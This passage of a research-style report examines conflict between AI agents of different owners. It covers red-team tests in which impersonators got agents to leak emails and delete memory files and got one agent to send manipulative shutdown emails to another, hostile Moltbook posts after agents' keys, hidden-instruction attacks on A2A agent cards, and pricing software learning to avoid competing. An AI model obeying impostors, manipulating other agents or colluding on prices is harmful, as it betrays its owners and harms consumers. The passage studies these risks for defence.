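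Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to Discord, a chat service. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and shared a Discord server that belonged to a researcher named Chris. Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared a server with their owner, Andy. The other researchers, as non-owners, could message the agents but had no authority over them.

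OpenClaw's security advice is not to give untrusted people this kind of access, because the program is for a single user. Shapira and colleagues ignored the advice so that the agents would face the sort of strangers a public agent meets.

The test is less useful for studying how agents of different owners treat each other. Eight of the 15 possible pairs among the six agents were on different servers, but only agents on the same server affected each other.

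### What outsiders could make an agent do

In several cases, a researcher wanted something that the agent's owner would have refused. One got Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails by claiming to be in a hurry, then got the text of nine that were unrelated to the researcher. Jarvis refused to give a social security number from an email but disclosed it when asked for the whole email. Another researcher sent Andy's agents more than ten emails with large attachments, and the email server stopped working.

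The most serious attack only required a researcher to change their Discord display name to "Chris". Ash noticed the change in the channel where they had already been talking, because the account number was the same. But when the researcher opened a new private channel, Ash accepted the false name and deleted its own memory and instruction files.

Other attempts failed. Ash would not forge the sender's address on an email, no matter how harmless the researcher made the request sound. Jarvis refused to alter stored emails, although it had access to the files. An agent also refused to use a public board to post a disguised message telling other agents to send their identifiers to a stranger.

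These cases involve opposed interests, but the opponent was a person. A hostile agent could have sent the same messages, so the results suggest an agent with broad permissions may defend its owner badly against other agents. They don't show that another owner's agent would attack without a person telling it to. Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of each weakness and did not estimate how often attacks succeed.

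The researchers think the agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently or most recently. This fits the idea that language models are too accommodating to fight.

### When one agent affected another

People started most of the episodes between agents too.

| Episode | Agents | What started it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown emails | Ash and Flux | A researcher planted instructions | Ash tried to manipulate Flux into shutting down |
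| Endless conversation | Ash and Flux | A researcher told each to answer the other | They talked for about an hour, then stopped |
| Downloading papers | Doug and Mira | A request that Doug teach Mira | Mira found a method that worked |
| False owner | Doug and Mira | A researcher claimed to be the real Andy | Both refused, but checked the claim badly |
| Suspicious request | Doug and Mira | Andy reminded them to check their email | Doug warned Mira about a researcher |

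The shutdown emails look most like conflict. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to save a link to it in its memory. The researcher, who could still edit the text, later added holidays with special rules. On one of them, "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash was supposed to make other agents shut down. Ash initially refused about half of the holiday instructions, but the researcher kept rewording them until it complied. Ash sent Flux six manipulative emails. It also gave Jarvis the link to the constitution without being told to.

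Ash had nothing to gain from shutting Flux down. The two agents were not competing for a job or a limited resource, and they would have had no dispute without the planted rules. Someone who saw only the six emails might have concluded that the agents were enemies.

Doug and Mira cooperated, but not always well. When the false Andy wrote that an impostor had taken over the real Andy's Discord account, they asked that account whether it was genuine, then treated each other's agreement as further evidence. After Doug's warning about the other researcher, Mira promised to refuse such requests in future, but Shapira and colleagues found no record of the promise in Mira's memory files.

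The endless conversation also shows that an account of agent failure can be exaggerated, although people concerned about under-reporting usually assume that errors understate failures. Shapira and colleagues first reported that the conversation lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. In a revised version of their paper, they cut the duration to about an hour and noted that the agents had ended the conversation themselves.

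Contact with agents outside the test was rare. Ash once disabled its own email program to protect a researcher's secret and then described this on the message board Moltbook. Another agent put Ash on its "arrests" list for stealing credentials, but Shapira and colleagues report no consequences. After the two weeks, a researcher posing as Chris got Ash to email an invented accusation to all its contacts. One log is labelled as showing that Ash contacted more than 52 agents. The email could have harmed someone's reputation, but again a person had ordered it.

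### What the agents said on Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a message board for AI agents, laid out like Reddit. It was a much larger meeting place for agents of different owners than the two Discord servers. Meta bought it in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

In *Interaction Theater*, Shekkizhar and Earle (2026) analysed about 800,000 posts, 3.5 million comments and 78,000 agent profiles from the board's first three weeks. They measured how specific comments were to the posts above them to find out whether agents were responding to each other or just writing in the same place.

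They removed common words such as "the" and divided the number of words a comment shared with its post by the number of different words in the two combined. If a post and a comment together contain 20 different words and share two of them, the score is 0.10. They then subtracted the comment's average score against ten random posts. If that average is 0.02, the comment's specificity is 0.08. A positive specificity means the comment fits its own post better than it fits the random posts on average.

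In a sample of about 50,000 comment-post pairs, 65% of comments shared no distinguishing vocabulary with their post. Across the whole collection, only 5% of comments were replies to other comments. By the fifteenth comment on a post, only about a third of the words were new to the discussion.

Shared words are a crude measure of relevance, because a comment can discuss the same topic in different language. Shekkizhar and Earle checked this by using a model to compare meanings. Of the 56% of comments that shared no content words with their post, 29% were still related to it in meaning. These comments make up about 16% of the whole sample, so the 65% figure somewhat overstates how much of the conversation was irrelevant.

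In the same study, a language model labelled 28% of 2,000 comments as spam and 22% as off topic. These percentages do not describe the whole board, because the sample contained fixed numbers of comments with high, zero and negative specificity.

Later data suggest that the problem lasted beyond the first few weeks. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) compared Moltbook with Reddit using posts up to 31 July. Moltbook's communities were more alike than Reddit's, and the connection between a community's identity and its content weakened over time.

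In some ways the board did resemble a human forum. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) studied more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments and found similar patterns, such as a small number of very active accounts and attention that fades with time. But these patterns concern how much agents post and how popular the posts are, and can appear even if few agents read each other carefully.

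### How many posts did people steer?

Some of Moltbook's most famous posts announced a new religion or declared hostility to humanity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) traced six such viral episodes and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

Li used the timing of posts to estimate whether an agent was acting autonomously or under human influence. OpenClaw agents typically woke every four hours or more to visit the board, but a person could tell an agent to post at any moment. Li therefore divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. A ratio below 0.5 suggested an autonomous agent, and one above 1 suggested human influence. Of 9,838 agents with enough posts to classify, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

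These figures are rough estimates. Suppose an autonomous agent visits at exactly regular intervals but posts only when it finds something interesting, which happens with probability q on each visit. The ratio for the gaps between its posts is √(1 − q), which is below 0.5 only if q is above 3/4. An agent that posts after one visit in ten has a ratio of about 0.95, so it falls into the middle group even if no human has intervened.

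Interruptions can distort the ratio even more. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours during Li's study. An agent with nine gaps of four hours and one of 48 has a ratio of about 1.6 if the calculation includes the long gap, which makes it look human-influenced. The true share of autonomous agents was therefore probably higher than 15.3%.

Evidence besides timing also points to human influence. Li cites the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the board's claimed 1.5 million agents. Four accounts wrote 32% of all the comments in Li's data, sometimes less than a second apart, so the raw number of comments is a poor guide to how often independent agents met.

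Human steering can also produce quarrels on the board. If two people dictate insults through their agents, the dispute is between the people, so it provides little evidence about p, the chance that agents with opposed interests will come into conflict without human steering.

### Why different owners are not enough

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu et al., 2026) proposes that an agent society requires "individualized objectives", which each agent can pursue even when they clash with the goals of others. Agents in a pipeline with a common principal lack such objectives, but an agent that seeks its own profit in a market has one, even if every other agent there also seeks profit. Lee and colleagues found only limited evidence of stable, differing objectives on Moltbook, because outsiders can't see most of the owners' instructions.

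Even clearly different objectives would not be enough to cause conflict. Suppose one owner wants their agent to publish a poem every day and another wants a daily joke about the weather. Neither agent can do much to help or hinder the other, so they have nothing to bargain over and no reason to fight. Conflict requires that one agent's actions affect what the other's owner gets, and that the owners want different outcomes.

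The earlier cases also show that agents don't need different owners to have opposed stakes.

| | Little or nothing at stake between the agents | Opposed stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Same owner | Subagents researching parts of one question | Three agents told to rewrite one backend in different languages |
| Different owners | Most conversations on Moltbook | Agents haggling over a second-hand bike |

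Agents of different owners have met millions of times on Moltbook, but only a tiny share of those meetings count toward N, the number of encounters between agents with opposed interests. If one in 100,000 of the site's 3.5 million comments had opposed stakes, they would add only 35 encounters to N. By contrast, all 186 deals in Anthropic's office market were between agents with opposed stakes. The scarcity of conflict on Moltbook is therefore weak evidence that agents of different owners get along.

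Shekkizhar and Earle suggest that the conversations may also have been empty because language models learn to talk with one partner at a time and may not know how to behave on a forum. They also point out that Moltbook provided no shared task and no feedback apart from upvotes. The message boards of OpenAI's test agents support the second point, because those agents had a reason to read each other's posts and did so.

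The comparison does not isolate the effect of stakes, because OpenAI's agents also ran on newer models and had the same owner. A better experiment would give the same agents the same board twice, once with nothing to win and once with a prize that only some of them could share. If their replies became more relevant with the prize and they began to bargain or obstruct each other, the stakes would be the likely cause.

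A small gathering in New York had even less at stake. The Indian Express, in a story from *The New York Times* (2026), describes a dinner for technology founders and investors where 14 of their agents met in a chatroom. The organiser limited the chat to 30 minutes, banned links and allowed agents to share only what their owners had approved. One agent challenged the others to name a decision they could make together without their owners. One owner enjoyed the debate but concluded that the agents "didn't achieve anything".

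### Harm between agents in 2026

Agents on Moltbook had things worth taking. Many held API keys, codes that give access to online services, and some could run commands on their owners' computers. Hostile posts on the board often targeted both.

In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from the board's first 17 days. The model labelled 18.28% as harmful, but most of these were in the "manipulative" category, which 10a Labs warns may include too many posts. Two accounts, probably run by one person, produced 7,179 harmful posts, nearly 5,000 of them in a single minute.

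Only 1.48% of all posts, or 3,378, were explicitly malicious. Some were requests for agents' keys, and others were offers of "skills" (files of instructions that extend what an agent can do) from untrusted sites. An agent that accepted one post's offer of free access to a Claude model would have sent its requests through a stranger's server.

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, found that 31.9% of the attacks they identified on Moltbook used social engineering (persuading the target with a false story), while only 3.7% used prompt injection. These percentages do not measure how often either kind of attack succeeded.

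10a Labs documented many attempts at harm but no confirmed victims, because it did not measure whether any agent obeyed a malicious post. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher had arranged the clearest attempt by one agent to harm another, Ash's emails to Flux. Neither study documents an agent independently deciding to harm another owner's agent.

The lack of confirmed victims is not strong evidence that there were none. If ten agents with broad permissions had read each of the 3,378 malicious posts, and one reading in 1,000 had led an agent to obey, about 34 agents would have been compromised. Their owners might have noticed an unexpected bill or a stolen key without learning that a Moltbook post had caused it, and the theft would not have appeared in the site's public data.

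Personal agents are spreading well beyond Moltbook. Meta's Muse passed 500,000 users in its first week, according to The Indian Express, and OpenAI has launched a similar service called Dots. People use these assistants to answer email and book travel. When two assistants have to agree on a date or a refund, their owners will often want different things.

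## Pricing and trading algorithms of rival firms

Rival companies used programs in the same markets long before people used language models to negotiate refunds. Some petrol stations use software that changes their prices many times a day, and trading firms use programs that buy and sell within seconds. These programs act for owners with opposing interests and handle real money, so if the exposure explanation is right, they should already have produced some of the failures that few people have reported among language-model agents.

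### Finding the software in the prices

The best evidence comes from German petrol stations. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) was the first study of how the spread of pricing software affected competition in a real market. Trade publications reported that such software became widely available to German stations in 2017, but stations and software companies rarely disclose who uses it, so the economists had to infer this from the stations' prices.

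They could do so because German stations have had to report their price changes to a government office since 2013, and must do it within a minute. Apps then show drivers the cheapest station nearby. An earlier draft of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), covers 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. For each station, the economists looked for a lasting change in three habits:

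- how many times a day it changed its price;
- how large the changes were;
- how quickly it responded when a rival changed its price.

They tested each week as a possible turning point and chose the one with the strongest statistical evidence. A single habit can change for many reasons, such as a new manager, so they counted a station as an adopter only if at least two habits changed within four weeks of each other. This gave 3,323 adopters, about a fifth of all stations. More than half switched in the spring or summer of 2017, which is reassuring because the test did not use the software's reported arrival date.

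Two of the economists describe the accepted version of the study in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023). The study now uses four markers, including how stations react to oil prices and local weather, and again finds that about 20% of stations adopted pricing algorithms.

Stations that adopted pricing algorithms faced more competition and were in more densely populated areas than other stations, so simply comparing the two groups could mislead. The economists therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. A head office that pays for training or equipment makes adoption more likely for reasons unrelated to the local market. This method fails if the head office changed something else at the same time, for example by telling all its stations to avoid price wars.

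### Margins rose only when both rivals adopted

A station's margin here is its price after value-added tax and fuel taxes, minus the wholesale price. It averaged 8.3 cents per litre. The 2021 draft gives these estimates of how adoption changed it:

| Who adopted | Change in margin (cents per litre) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| A station with no rival in its postcode | +0.3 | 0.5 |
| A station with at least one rival in its postcode | +0.9 | 0.2 |
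| One of the two stations in a postcode | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Both stations in a postcode | +3.2 | 1.2 |

The true value probably lies within about two standard errors of each estimate, so only the 0.9 and 3.2 cent increases are clearly different from zero.

Software could raise margins without weakening competition, for instance by predicting demand better. In that case, stations without rivals should gain too, but their average margins barely changed. This is only limited evidence against that explanation, because the true gain for those stations could be as high as 1.3 cents, more than the 0.9 cents for stations with rivals.

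The evidence from postcodes with two stations is more convincing. Better forecasts should help a station even if its rival has none, but average margins did not rise when only one station adopted a pricing algorithm. When both did, margins rose by about 38%. Prices rose by about 4 cents per litre, which adds about €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

The exact size of the increase is uncertain. Only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station postcodes had two adopters, and the statistical range is about 10% to 66%. The estimate has also changed between versions. Assad and co-authors estimated 28% in their first working paper, and Clark and Ershov report almost 40% for markets with two or three stations. Ershov gave 30% in a later webinar, MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). In every version, margins rose substantially when all rivals adopted.

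No station confirmed that it used the software, so what looked like a program could have been a new human pricing policy. Some stations might also have looked like adopters only because a neighbour's program made them react more often. The economists answer that many postcodes had just one apparent adopter, and that their results hold without the marker based on rivals' prices. The results also hold when they leave out Shell, which had promised some customers in 2015 that it would match nearby prices.

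### How software can learn not to compete

A price cut raises a firm's profit only until rivals match it. Suppose two fuel stations each sell 100 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents a litre, so each earns €10 an hour. One cuts its price by 1 cent and attracts all the drivers. It now sells 200 litres an hour at a margin of 9 cents and earns €18. When the other station matches the cut, they share the drivers again and each earns €9 an hour.

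The station that cut its price gains €8 for every hour before its rival responds, then loses €1 for every hour that prices stay low. If the rival takes an hour to respond, the cut loses money only if prices then stay low for more than eight hours. If the rival responds in five minutes, the station gains only 67 cents, which it loses after 40 minutes of lower prices.

This would also explain why both stations need the software. If only one has it, the slower station has little reason to cut its price, but the faster one can still profit by undercutting it. Once both respond quickly, neither can gain this way. The example exaggerates the difference in speed. Where response times changed, they fell only from 64 minutes to 54 on average, so which price changes the stations chose to follow may have mattered more.

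Pricing software can learn to keep prices high without being programmed to do so. Many pricing programs probably use reinforcement learning: they try different prices, record the results and become more likely to repeat what earned the most. If a rival responds quickly, a program that keeps trying price cuts will learn that they lose money. It may also learn that matching a rival's cut protects its own sales. Two such programs can stop undercutting each other without communicating.

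The German prices fit this account. When both stations in a postcode adopted pricing software, the chance that one would match the other's price cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points, but they became no more likely to follow a price increase. In postcodes without the software, the station that was usually more expensive undercut the other on about 10% of days. This almost stopped when both adopted it.

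Margins did not clearly rise until about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. Assad and colleagues compare this delay with simulations by Calvano and colleagues, in which the programs needed so many rounds of practice that real ones might take at least a year. The delay is also evidence against the idea that the programs were simply bad at competing, since that would have made margins high from the start.

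Prices can rise without what economists normally call collusion. Brown and MacKay's *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* describes a model in which fast software lets firms commit to a response, and this alone supports higher prices. Everyone's prices can rise in the model when a single firm gets better software, which did not happen in Germany. But the model also allows high prices when all firms have fast software, so it may still explain part of the increase that German drivers paid.

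Not all learning programs end up with high prices. In the simulations of *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), two sellers kept prices well above the competitive level only when both used one particular type of algorithm. Sellers with different algorithms mostly competed. It would therefore help to know whether the German rivals used the same product, but *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, says this is unclear. Harrington (2024) writes that German stations widely adopted software from the Danish company a2i Systems, but a2i told Assad and colleagues that it was never active in Germany. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to find out who uses which software.

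People can also interfere with the programs. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants chose whether to use a pricing algorithm. It found only limited evidence that the algorithm encouraged collusion, and participants often overrode it or undercut its prices. Petrol station owners seem to interfere less. According to one software company, 80% to 90% of them leave the default operation alone.

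### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour. The trouble began in the market for E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the regulators' account at length, and Mother Jones (2010) names the fund company involved as Waddell & Reed. The events unfolded as follows:

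1. The fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% as many contracts as the whole market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs hold contracts only briefly, bought some of them and quickly resold them, often to each other.
3. This reselling increased the trading volume, which told the fund's program to sell faster. Every 10,000 contracts that the traders passed around in a minute raised its next target by 900, although no lasting buyer had appeared.
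4. After 13 minutes, buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day.
5. An automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds, and prices then began to recover.

The fall had already spread to other markets. In 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level.

The high-frequency programs had not malfunctioned. Kirilenko and colleagues found that their trading pattern was the same during the crash as on the three previous days. In a 2014 version of the study, they conclude that these traders contributed to the crash but did not cause it. The programs were in conflict, competing to trade before prices moved, but there is no sign that any of them was trying to damage another.

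Regulators could reconstruct the events because their data identified the buyer's and seller's accounts in every E-mini trade, while the public sees only prices and quantities. An early version of the study by Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. The CFTC (2010), the US futures regulator, reported that its staff and the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission published preliminary findings 12 days after the crash. Their full report followed less than five months after the crash.

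### Landlords who used the same software

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords based on figures they provide about their rents and empty flats. Tenants and government lawyers allege that the software also used rival landlords' confidential figures, which helped them all keep rents high. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* adds that the software had features designed to limit rent cuts, and that competing property managers shared sensitive information at meetings RealPage hosted.

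This arrangement requires no learning and no contact between the landlords' own programs. Suppose two neighbouring landlords both have empty flats, and each would cut rents for fear that the other will cut first. An adviser that sees both landlords' figures can recommend that neither cut, and if both follow this advice, neither loses tenants to the other. Clark and Ershov compare such a system to the hub of a wheel, with the competing companies as the spokes.

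Landlords do not have to follow RealPage's rent recommendations. A lawyer for the company argues in The Independent's *DOJ touts victory for renters as deal is reached over 'secret algorithm'* that its past use of combined, anonymous data led to lower rents and fewer empty flats.

By early December 2026, the main cases had reached these stages:

- The federal case against RealPage ended in a settlement. The company must accept a monitor for three years, according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025), and may train its software only on confidential data that is at least a year old. It paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reports that a judge approved the deal in 2026.
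- Ten states that had joined the federal lawsuit stayed out of this settlement. When the judge approved it, North Carolina was still pursuing its own case.
- Tenants have settled with 41 landlords and property managers for $359.9 million. A federal judge in Tennessee gave final approval on 15 October 2026, as IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* reports. The landlords deny wrongdoing, and the tenants' claims against RealPage and the remaining defendants continue.

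The Tennessee court has not ruled on whether anyone fixed rents. The settlement will divide the money using estimated overcharges of 2% to 13%, depending on the local market. On a rent of $1,500, that would be $30 to $195 a month.

### Exposure and detection in the three cases

| Case | How the rivals' systems interacted | Who bore the cost | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| German petrol | Probably separate programs that watched each other's prices | Drivers | Outside economists studied public price data |
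| Flash Crash | Separate programs that traded on the same markets | Investors who traded at extreme prices | The crash was obvious, and regulators traced it through trading records |
| RealPage | One company's software advised many landlords | Tenants, according to the lawsuits | Tenants and governments sued |

The German stations offer an unusually direct test of the exposure explanation. Two stations in one postcode compete for drivers with or without pricing software, so adopting it did not change their owners' interests. Margins stayed level when only one station used the software and rose when both did. This is roughly what the exposure explanation predicts, though an average over about 100 postcodes can't show how many pairs of programs stopped competing.

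The Flash Crash suggests that p, the chance that an encounter goes wrong, depends greatly on the kind of failure. Trading programs with opposed interests interact constantly, usually without a crash, so the chance of a dramatic failure in any one encounter must be tiny. Quiet failures, such as high petrol prices, may be much more common. A scarcity of reports of dramatic failures among language-model agents would therefore be weak evidence that these agents rarely interact.

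The RealPage case shows that encounters can be hard to count. The landlords used the same software, so a survey of meetings between different owners' agents would find none, even though the software served landlords with competing interests. A count of N should therefore include shared services that act for competitors.

The petrol case strongly supports one part of the under-reporting explanation, that failures go unnoticed when they look like normal business. Every price was public within minutes, yet the effect was discovered through a statistical study in 2020, not an incident report. Drivers could not have known that a tank should have cost €2 less. The stations may also have had nothing to report. Clark and Ershov explain that adopting such software independently would not break competition law in most countries, because the law focuses on communication between competitors. *EU Regulations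 Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) cites the petrol stations and the Flash Crash in arguing that incident rules should cover harm from interacting systems.

Few other markets publish every seller's price minute by minute, so economists could easily miss a similar effect elsewhere. But the same public data let German fuel stations watch each other closely, which makes high prices easier to maintain. This failure may be both easier to find and more common in Germany than elsewhere, so it would be wrong to assume that every market with pricing software has a hidden 38% increase.

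All three cases are also known precisely because somebody noticed them, so they can't reveal what share of failures nobody has found.

### Whether language-model agents would behave the same way

None of these systems was a language-model agent. Petrol software only sets prices and can learn from a constant stream of sales, whereas a procurement agent that negotiates with a supplier twice a year gets far too little feedback to learn this way. A language model may also refuse to join a cartel, as some did in the vending-machine simulations. The German figures therefore poorly predict how much language-model agents would raise prices.

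However, language models may not need a year of practice. Their training data includes accounts of price wars and cartels, and the sellers in Anthropic's pricing game matched each other's prices even without a private channel. If a company gave a language-model agent the same job as the petrol software, with the same price data and the same instruction to maximise profit, the agent would have the same reason to stop undercutting its rival.

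The Flash Crash depended on a fixed rule rather than on learning. A language-model agent with an order to sell at 9% of recent trading volume could also follow it regardless of price, but it might notice that prices had collapsed and ask its owner whether to continue. It would need to do so quickly, since the worst of the crash took only minutes. The RealPage arrangement would carry over to language models more easily, because one could replace the software that recommends rents without changing whose data is used.

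High prices are equally hard to detect whatever type of program sets them. If a language-model agent keeps petrol 4 cents too expensive, drivers see the same price on the sign as they would if another type of program had set it. Investigators might have better evidence than the economists had in Germany, but only if the station's owner let them read the agent's written reasoning.

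## Protocols that connect and pay agents across organisations

Petrol stations' pricing programs could affect each other just by reading public prices, but a buyer's agent dealing with a seller's agent has to find it, exchange messages in a format both can read, and pay in a way both owners trust. Since 2025, technology and payment companies have published protocols, or shared technical rules, for all three tasks. If these are widely adopted, they could greatly increase N, the number of encounters between agents with opposed interests. In late 2026, though, a typical agent purchase still seemed to involve one agent and an ordinary website.

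### Connecting to a tool or to another agent

Agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to reach tools and data, such as a calendar or a customer database. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent hand work to another. Ghumare (2026) explains in the developer guide *A2A v1.0* that A2A assumes the other agent is opaque, so the agent asking for work can see what the other offers and how far the work has got, but not its tools, memory, model or plans. This also suits bargaining, because a seller's agent can keep its lowest acceptable price private.

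An observer can't tell from the choice of protocol whose interests are at stake. A shop could offer its catalogue as an MCP tool that lists the most profitable products first, and a company could use A2A only to connect two of its own departments.

Google released A2A in April 2025 and two months later gave it to the Linux Foundation, which looks after open-source projects. Version 1.0 became final on 12 March 2026. In August the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP.

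### Buying a pair of sneakers

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a sample order for a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers that cost $199. AP2, which came from Google, is a protocol for payments that agents make on people's behalf. Suppose the buyer won't be around to approve the final order, and both the buyer and the shop have agents that support A2A. The purchase could then go like this:

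1. The buyer sets the limits. The buyer's agent drafts two "open mandates", which are authorisations with conditions attached. One lists the acceptable shoes and shops, and the other can set a budget, say $220. The buyer reads both on a screen that no language model controls and approves them, for example with a fingerprint. In the sample, the permission to buy lasts one hour.
2. The buyer's agent finds the shop's agent. The shop publishes an agent card, a file at a fixed address on its website that lists what its agent can do, how to reach it and how to log in.
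3. The agents talk. The buyer's agent sends a message, and the shop's agent opens a task with its own ID. The task moves between states such as "working", "completed" and "rejected". If the shop's agent needs to know the shoe size, it switches the task to "input required" and waits.
4. The shop makes an offer. It signs a checkout, a document that states the item, the price and the 30-day return policy.
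5. The buyer's agent accepts. It signs two "closed mandates", one for this order and one for this payment. Both contain a hash of the checkout, which is a short code calculated from its text. If anybody changes the price later, the code will no longer match.
6. The money moves. A credential provider, which supplies the buyer's payment details, checks the payment against the budget and issues a token that the shop can charge. The shop checks that the order meets the buyer's conditions, and its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this order.
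7. The shop and the processor send back signed receipts.

If the buyer is present, they approve the finished order themselves and don't need to set conditions in advance.

AP2's current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires ordinary code to do all the checking, because "the Agent itself is a potential attacker". This precaution is sensible, since people in *Agents of Chaos* talked agents into disclosing private emails. Even if a seller's agent talks a buyer's agent into agreeing to pay $300, the credential provider should refuse, because that is over the signed budget.

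AP2 is designed for buyers who use an agent, but the shop can run on ordinary software. A count of AP2 purchases could therefore greatly overstate how often agents with different owners interact.

### What the signatures leave open

| Stage | What the protocols can secure | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the shop | Nobody has altered a signed agent card | Whether the shop is honest |
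| Talking | Each agent can require the other to log in | Whether the agents tell the truth, and what else they agree |
| Offer | The shop can't easily deny its terms | Whether the shoes are genuine and the price is competitive |
| Acceptance | The order fits the buyer's conditions | Whether a better deal was available |
| Payment | The payment belongs to this order | Who bears the loss if something goes wrong |
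| Afterwards | Signed receipts match the order | Who keeps the agents' messages, and for how long |

Ghumare describes two attacks on agent cards. An attacker can copy a trusted card and change only the address, so that the buyer's agent sends its request to the wrong place. An attacker can also hide instructions in a card's descriptions, which the buyer's agent reads before deciding whom to contact. Checking the card's signature stops the first attack if the buyer's agent knows the real shop's key, but not the second, because a dishonest shop can sign its own hidden instructions. A2A also has no standard registry of agents, so each buyer has to decide which shops to trust.

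AP2 can limit the damage from hidden instructions. In the marketplace that Bansal and colleagues simulated, such instructions sometimes diverted all of a weak model's payments to a dishonest business. If the buyer's mandate had listed the acceptable businesses, no other business would have been paid. But a listed business could still lie about its products and be paid, as long as the order stayed within budget.

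#### The buyer's budget

The budget in a payment mandate is close to the buyer's reservation price, the most they would pay. AP2 shares the budget with the credential provider and the payment processor but not with the shop. However, one company can play several of these roles, so a shop that processes its own payments might see that the buyer would have paid $220 for $199 sneakers. The price of that order is already fixed, but the shop could use the information next time.

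The earlier sealed-offer game illustrates how much this could matter. If values and costs there range from $0 to $1, each side gains about 7 cents on average under the linear rules, counting rounds with no sale. If the seller knows the buyer's value and can make a final offer just below it, the seller's average gain rises to almost 17 cents and the buyer's falls to nearly zero.

In that second case, every worthwhile sale goes through, but the market can still be bad for buyers. Counting failed deals would therefore miss some of the harm.

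Buyers could protect themselves by signing a budget below what the item is worth to them, but some deals that would benefit both sides would then fail again. A signature proves that the buyer authorised payments up to $220, not that the shoes are worth $220 to them. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem therefore still applies, even with better cryptography.

#### Price agreements between shops

A2A doesn't limit which agents can contact each other. A rival shop's agent can read a shop's card and open a task just as a buyer's agent can, if the shop lets it log in. In Anthropic's pricing experiment, the sellers' agents used a private channel to agree on minimum prices, and A2A could provide such a channel between real companies.

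AP2 would not expose such an agreement. If two shops had fixed the price of the sneakers at $199 when competition would have brought it down to $170, every check in the purchase would still pass. The buyer would have a valid offer, a payment within budget and two genuine receipts.

### Who keeps the records

AP2 lists who may be able to supply each record if there is a dispute:

| Record | Buyer's agent | Shop | Credential provider, card network and payment processor |
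|---|---|---|---|
| Order authorisation and receipt | Yes | Yes | No |
| Payment authorisation and receipt | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the buyer's agent appears on both lists, and it is classed in AP2 as a potential attacker. It would have trouble forging the shop's or the processor's signature, but it could lose or withhold a record. Investigators could instead get the two halves from different companies and use the hash to match them. The specification has no rules on how long anyone must keep the records or how to retrieve them.

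Neither half includes the negotiation. If the shop's agent falsely claimed that another customer was about to buy the last pair, that message would be in the A2A records, if anywhere. Ghumare notes that A2A stores tasks in the computer's working memory by default, so a restart erases them unless the developer has added a database. One request may also pass through several systems that each keep a separate log.

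Failed negotiations would leave the fewest records. Ghumare explains that an agent may answer a simple request with a single message, without creating a task. Suppose the buyer's agent asks for the price, the shop's agent replies "$240", and the buyer's agent leaves because its limit is $220. If the shop would have accepted $210, this is a bargaining failure, but it leaves no order, payment or receipt, and perhaps not even a task. AP2's signed records therefore cover completed deals much better than missed ones.

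### The payment schemes by function

The schemes of OpenAI, Google, Visa and Mastercard do partly different jobs, and one purchase could use several of them.

- Presenting products: The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which Stripe developed with OpenAI, lets shops send their products and promotions to ChatGPT. Mastercard's Agent Connect also helps agents find shops.
- Recording permission: Google's AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent both record what the buyer wanted. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry standards body, announced in April that it would draw on both to develop common specifications.
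- Paying: Mastercard's Agent Pay, Visa's agent tokens and OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet replace the buyer's card details with a substitute that an agent can use more safely.
- Recognising agents: Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps shops tell approved agents from other automated visitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* names Microsoft, Stripe, Shopify and Worldpay as Visa's partners in it.

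AP2 doesn't handle catalogues or shopping carts, so it has to work inside a broader protocol, such as the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP). In UCP, the buyer's authorisation must include the shop's signature on the terms, which ties the two sides' commitments together. AP2 comes with sample purchases for ordinary cards and for x402, a protocol for payments between programs.

#### OpenAI's first attempt

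ACP originally handled the whole purchase. OpenAI launched it in September 2025 with Instant Checkout, which let people buy products without leaving ChatGPT. OpenAI described ChatGPT as the user's agent. It passed the order to the shop, which handled payment and delivery through its existing systems.

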